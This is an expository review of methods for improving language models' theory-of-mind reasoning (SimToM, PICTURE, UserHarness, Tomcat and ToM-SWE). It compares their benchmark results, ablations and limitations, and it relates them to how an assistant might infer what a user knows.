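Reminding a model to consider what a person knows helps in tests, but the model can still misjudge this or lose track of it halfway through an answer. Several methods therefore make perspective-taking a separate step with a written result. Unlike the training on SynchToM, these methods change only the model's instructions or the software around it. Most of the evidence for them comes from tests about characters in stories. Only ToM-SWE, a system for software developers, was used by real people.

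### Keeping only what the person knows

SimToM prompts a model twice instead of once. The model first receives the whole story and lists the events a character knows about. It then receives only those events and answers the original question. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from simulation theory, a philosophical account in which people understand others by imagining themselves in their place and then reasoning as usual.

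In their example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. She adds cinnamon and serves the drink. A model that reads the whole story often answers that she thinks she served oat milk. SimToM's second prompt doesn't mention the oat milk, so the model can't use that information in its answer. Zhang's software removed hidden content from role-play scenes for the same reason, but in SimToM the model has to select what to remove.

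On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74.3% when it reasoned step by step, and 87.8% with SimToM. On BigToM, which GPT-4 had helped to write, the model scored 93.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 92.0% with SimToM.

Further experiments with GPT-3.5 show which part of the method matters. These are its scores on false-belief questions, in percent:

| How GPT-3.5 reached its answer | ToMi | BigToM |
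|---|---|---|
| Directly | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| Step by step | 34.0 | 56.3 |
| Filtering and answering in a single prompt | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| SimToM with three worked examples of filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| A person filters the story, then GPT-3.5 answers | 96.0 | 96.0 |

The third row shows that separating the two steps matters. When GPT-3.5 did both in one prompt, the true state of affairs was still in its context as it answered, and it often reported that instead of what the character believed. When a person filtered the story first (last row), GPT-3.5 answered almost every question correctly. Most of SimToM's remaining errors therefore came from deciding what the character knew.

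That decision is harder outside a story, because no narrator has written down everything that happened. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions drawn mostly from everyday situations, such as one about a blog post by someone whose romantic interest hadn't replied to a message. These questions contained little to filter out, so the model had to fill in what was missing. For the blog post, GPT-3.5 wrote that the other person might have been busy with schoolwork, a good guess based on a passing mention of studying. In another case, it invented a premise and built a detailed perspective on it.

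### Saying what the person doesn't know

Jeon and Lee (2026) argue in *PICTURE* that the filtering itself causes mistakes. In one ToMi story, Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The question is where Liam will look for it.

When GPT-3.5 filtered this story for SimToM, it kept only Liam's arrival and departure. It correctly cut the move to the bottle, but it also cut any mention of the crate. It then had to choose between the crate and the bottle with no information about either, and chose the bottle.

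PICTURE instead prompts the model to say what Liam does *and doesn't* know, and lets it answer in ordinary prose. GPT-3.5 went through the events in order and wrote that Liam knows the radish is in the crate but doesn't know about Owen's move, so he will look in the crate. A second prompt extracts the final answer from this reasoning. The bottle stays in the model's context throughout, but with a note that Liam is unaware of it.

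Jeon and Lee checked 50 false-belief questions by hand. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 treated an unknown event as known in 18% of them and a known event as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. They attribute SimToM's errors to its strict output format, which allows the model to return only a subset of the story, without explanation. Adding a filtering step to PICTURE lowered its score on FANToM's false-belief questions from 58.1% to 34.6%, which supports their view.

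These are GPT-4o's scores on false-belief questions, in percent:

| Test | Direct answer | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 88.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| ToMi | 80.2 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| FANToM | 52.5 | 79.6 | 91.5 |

PICTURE beat the best competing prompt by an average of 7.3 points across four old models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models). On three newer but small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B), it led by seven to ten points on ToMi but only about two on FANToM, whose conversations are closer to those an assistant handles.

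Any method that makes a model more likely to answer that a person doesn't know something will also tend to raise its score on false-belief questions. An assistant with this bias would sometimes explain what its user already knows. With PICTURE, GPT-4o's accuracy on FANToM's *true*-belief questions fell from 89.0% to 79.6%, but its overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 87.3%, so the method did much more than shift the model toward "doesn't know".

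Some of the gain on ToMi comes from rules in the prompt. Both SimToM and PICTURE tell the model that characters know everything that happens in the room they are in, and nothing that happens there after they leave. Jeon and Lee tested how much these rules help by adding them to a plain step-by-step prompt for GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 on ToMi | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.3 | 77.5 |
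| Step by step, with the rules | 78.8 | 48.0 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 |
| PICTURE | 83.5 | 71.9 |

The rules alone provided most of the improvement on false beliefs. GPT-3.5 still scored 76.7% on false beliefs when the prompt replaced PICTURE's question with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks. But the rules alone also made the model treat well-informed characters as uninformed. PICTURE's main advantage here seems to be that it kept most of the accuracy on true beliefs.

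When PICTURE fails, the model has usually misjudged what the character knows. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas from a crate to a bathtub, and she leaves afterward, but GPT-3.5 wrote that she left before the move. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 80% contained this kind of error. The rest left out a step, often what a second person believed.

PICTURE suits an assistant better than SimToM because the assistant needs the hotel's log to report what is in it. Stating that the user doesn't know when the server last started guards against leakage and helps the assistant decide what to tell them.

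### Building a record of beliefs

In PICTURE, the model still tracks everyone's beliefs in the text it writes. UserHarness, released by Qian and colleagues in May 2026, moves much of that work into software and then checks each possible answer against the result.

First, the model translates the story into simple facts: who is involved, what changes, who sees each change, who receives each message, and what people want. It also extracts the claim in each answer option.

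The software then applies the observation-belief-action chain to those facts, one event at a time. This produces a *trace* for each person, a table with one row per step. Row $t$ contains the true state ($E_t$), what the person observed ($O_t$), what they believed ($B_t$) and what they did ($A_t$). Nested beliefs have their own entries.

Next, the software compares each answer option with the trace and picks the one that fits best. It rejects any option that requires the person to know about an event they missed, or to act against their beliefs and goal.

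The story about the radish gives this trace:

| Event | Where the radish is | What Liam observes | Where Liam thinks it is | Where Owen thinks Liam thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are in the yard | Crate | Radish in the crate | Crate | Crate |
| Liam leaves | Crate | His own departure | Crate | Crate |
| Owen moves the radish | Bottle | Nothing | Crate | Crate |

Liam wants the radish and thinks it is in the crate, so he will look there. The software rejects "bottle" because Liam would have to know about the last event, which he didn't observe. The same trace can be used to answer other questions, since the second column shows where the radish really is and the last column shows what Owen thinks Liam believes. That last entry stays at "crate" because Owen saw Liam leave.

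Finally, the model reviews the software's answer, which it is instructed to accept unless it finds a definite contradiction and another option has none. If the software can't reach an answer, the model answers the question itself using the same rules about who can know what.

Qian and colleagues restrict the model in this way because letting it freely overrule the software lowered average accuracy with every model they tried. Many of the answers the models rejected were right, and the models caught few of the real mistakes.

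### The scores and where they come from

With Claude Opus 4.7, UserHarness averaged 95.94% over five tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.61% when asked directly. The table gives results for each test, in percent, including a version that used only fixed rules and no language model:

| Test | GPT-5.4 asked directly | Fixed rules only | UserHarness with Llama-3.1-8B | UserHarness with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
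| ToMi | 79.72 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| BigToM | 86.92 | 6.75 | 82.83 | 97.67 |
| MMToM-QA | 48.67 | 91.33 | 96.67 | 97.83 |
| MuMA-ToM | 75.67 | 93.67 | 95.56 | 95.89 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.08 | 86.42 | 86.42 | 86.83 |
| Average | 72.61 | 75.63 | 92.29 | 95.64 |

On the four tests other than BigToM, the fixed rules averaged 92.9% without any model, and GPT-5.4 added only about two points. The high scores on those tests therefore reflect the rules much more than the model's understanding of people. Qian and colleagues accept part of this criticism and warn that some existing tests may overestimate what models can do.

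They also refined the fixed rules on the test questions, though not on the answers, so the rules could fit the particular wording of those questions. The full method also has its own setup for each test. Qian and colleagues describe this as a way to handle different formats, but some of these setups contain assumptions about people. In MuMA-ToM, for example, sending a listener to the right place counts as evidence of helping, and to the wrong place as evidence of hindering. Under that assumption, the user in the hotel example would look hostile if they told a colleague that the new timeout was already active, even though they would only be passing on their own mistake.

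BigToM shows why the method needs a model. Its stories cover such varied subjects, including milk, weather and faulty equipment, that simple text-matching rules can't reliably extract the facts. But the rules' score of 6.75% is far below the 50% or so that guessing would give on two-option questions. When the rules couldn't decide, the software chose a default answer, which must usually have been wrong on BigToM. The gap between 6.75% and the 97.67% scored with the model therefore exaggerates how much the model contributes.

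The comparison with direct prompting also has problems. The paper's text lists GPT-5.4 as the best model when asked directly, but in its table GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, has a higher average of 78.42%. That reduces UserHarness's lead over the best direct result from about 23 points to 17.5. Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors, which may help explain why Qwen3-14B scored just 6.2% on ToMi when asked directly.

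The best competing method, AutoToM, averaged 82.43%, but it ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For SimToM and several other methods, Qian and colleagues reused earlier results instead of running the methods on current models. UserHarness averaged 93.94% even with the small Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model doesn't explain its whole lead, but the rules prepared for each test could explain much of it.

The remaining errors are mostly in deeply nested beliefs, social goals and some predictions about what a person is looking for. On Hi-ToM, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4 scored less than half a point apart, so a better model made almost no difference there. The software can get a nested belief wrong when one person in the chain stops seeing what the others see. In MuMA-ToM, it has to combine what the listener came to believe with the speaker's goal, and the trace doesn't always provide enough information to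 determine that goal.

Even with these reservations, the results support the view that once somebody has established what happened and who saw it, working out simple beliefs is mostly a matter of keeping track of this information, which a small model with the right software can do. GPT-3.5's 96% on stories filtered by people also supports this. The difficult part for an assistant is first finding out what its user saw.

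### Working out what an incomplete request is for

UserHarness mostly answers questions about people whose situation the story describes. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests a method that has to infer an aim from a request and then plan how to help. Its agent, Tomcat, plays a grid game with a simulated partner who wants to reach one of several gems. Tomcat can fetch keys for the locked doors that block the way.

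In one scenario, the partner walks up to a red door and asks for "a red key for this door". A second red door stands between the first one and the gem, so Tomcat should bring two keys. It has to work out from the partner's movements which gem they want, then bring what they need to reach it instead of exactly what they asked for. Similarly, the user in the hotel example asked for a number but needs a restart.

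With a general description of the game and two solved scenarios, GPT-4o identified the partner's aim in 50% of cases. With seven solved examples and some extra rules, it reached 85%. The 52 human participants averaged 80.4% with the same information as the 50% version, except that they saw the scenes as animations. GPT-4o was therefore about 30 points behind people when given the same information. Its lead with the extra examples and rules could easily be chance, because the test has only 20 scenarios and 85% means 17 correct answers.

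The examples also raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 60% to 80% and Gemma-3-27B's from 5% to 30%. One of the extra rules told the model to infer which gem the partner wanted even when the request was unclear. The model only had to choose from a short list of gems, but an assistant's user has no such limited set of possible goals.

### A second agent that remembers the developer

An assistant can search past conversations for aims that a request leaves out. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent used only to model the developer. When the developer's intent is unclear, the coding agent can consult the second agent, which searches its memory and returns suggestions.

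The memory has three levels. The lowest stores complete past sessions. The middle level has a summary of each session, including what the developer wanted and which preferences they showed. The top level combines these into one profile, such as "prefers short replies, wants questions at the start, writes tests first". The second agent always reads the profile and can look up older sessions when it needs detail. After each session, it updates the memory.

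To test this, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called Stateful SWE. They collected 453 sessions from consenting developers, derived 15 developer profiles from them, and paired the profiles with 500 real software problems whose descriptions they had made vague. GPT-5 simulated the developers, with access to the full description of each problem, and answered questions according to the profile. One simulated developer, for example, answers only the first of several questions and ignores any that come after the work has started.

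With Claude Sonnet 4, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone, according to the paper's abstract and results section. The introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, but the first pair is the one to use because the results section also states the matching difference of 41.6 points. On an older benchmark with vague requests but no past sessions, the gain was smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%.

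Access to past sessions wasn't enough to produce the gain. When the coding agent searched the old sessions itself, it did worse than the two-agent system with every model, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it did worse than with no history at all (14.4% versus 18.7%). In a smaller trial of 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the code and the user model solved 27%.

The second agent's contribution is less clear. Automated tests determine whether a problem counts as solved, and many of the recorded preferences, such as how to name branches or write commit messages, do not affect the results. The simulated developer, however, has the missing details of the problem, and an agent that knows to ask its most important question first, before starting work, will learn more of them. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how to question a particular simulated user, and some from having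 a second model think about a vague request. Giving the second agent another developer's memory would help separate these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks on their own work. It made 174 suggestions over 209 sessions. The developers accepted 74.1% of them fully and another 12.1% after changes, or 86% in total. This is the only result in this group of methods that comes from real users.

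The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the suggestions improved the developers' work, and Zhou and colleagues make no claim about productivity. Some suggestions were easy to accept, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small, and a system with no information about the developer might have made them too. Others did depend on memory. One participant said the agent wrote out rules that were already in their earlier conversations. Suggestions did worse when the request was extremely vague, which is when a user model would be most valuable.

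ToM-SWE also uses the term "theory of mind" more narrowly than the story tests do. The paper's sample records cover the developer's intentions, preferences and communication style, but not what the developer has seen or wrongly believes. The system might record that the hotel's user likes short answers and still miss that the user thinks the server has read their edits.

### What each method has to know in advance

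The methods depend on different information, and an assistant in ordinary use would have only some of it:

| Method | What it needs | What an assistant would have |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | A full account of events and the name of the person to consider | The user's identity, but only part of what they saw |
| PICTURE | The same, often with rules about who sees or hears what | Its own messages, but not what the user read elsewhere |
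| UserHarness | Events, rules for the type of situation, and a list of possible answers | Some recorded events, but no ready-made list |
| Tomcat | The full map, the rules of the game and the possible goals | Seldom any of these |
| ToM-SWE | Past sessions with the same user | These, if the user returns and agrees to have them stored |

This information is missing in the hotel example. Suppose a developer gives a model the chat and the server log and asks which events the user knows about. The user clearly knows about their own edits, but nothing shows whether they have seen Monday's log entry, so SimToM and PICTURE would both depend on a guess.

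Even a complete record of what the user saw wouldn't reveal their false belief, because it comes from how they think servers work, not from an event they missed. A trace would indicate that the user still believes the timeout is 30 seconds. That is the server's real setting, so the software would find no misunderstanding unless somebody added a rule for what the user thinks saving the file does.

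The language model could suggest such a rule by listing several possible beliefs, including "saving the file applies the change at once". The software could then check which of them fit with the user making three edits and reloading the page. This would combine UserHarness's checking with the backward inference from actions to beliefs. It would also replace the ready-made answer options, though the model's list would have to include the correct belief.

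Memory could help with that list. If the same user was surprised last month that a different program needed a restart, a system like ToM-SWE could have saved the episode, making the right explanation easier to find. But the user may have since learned how restarts work, and the old note would not reflect that. Zhou and colleagues recommend telling users what the system stores and letting them delete it. Users would also need a way to correct notes about what they don't know, and each note should have a date.
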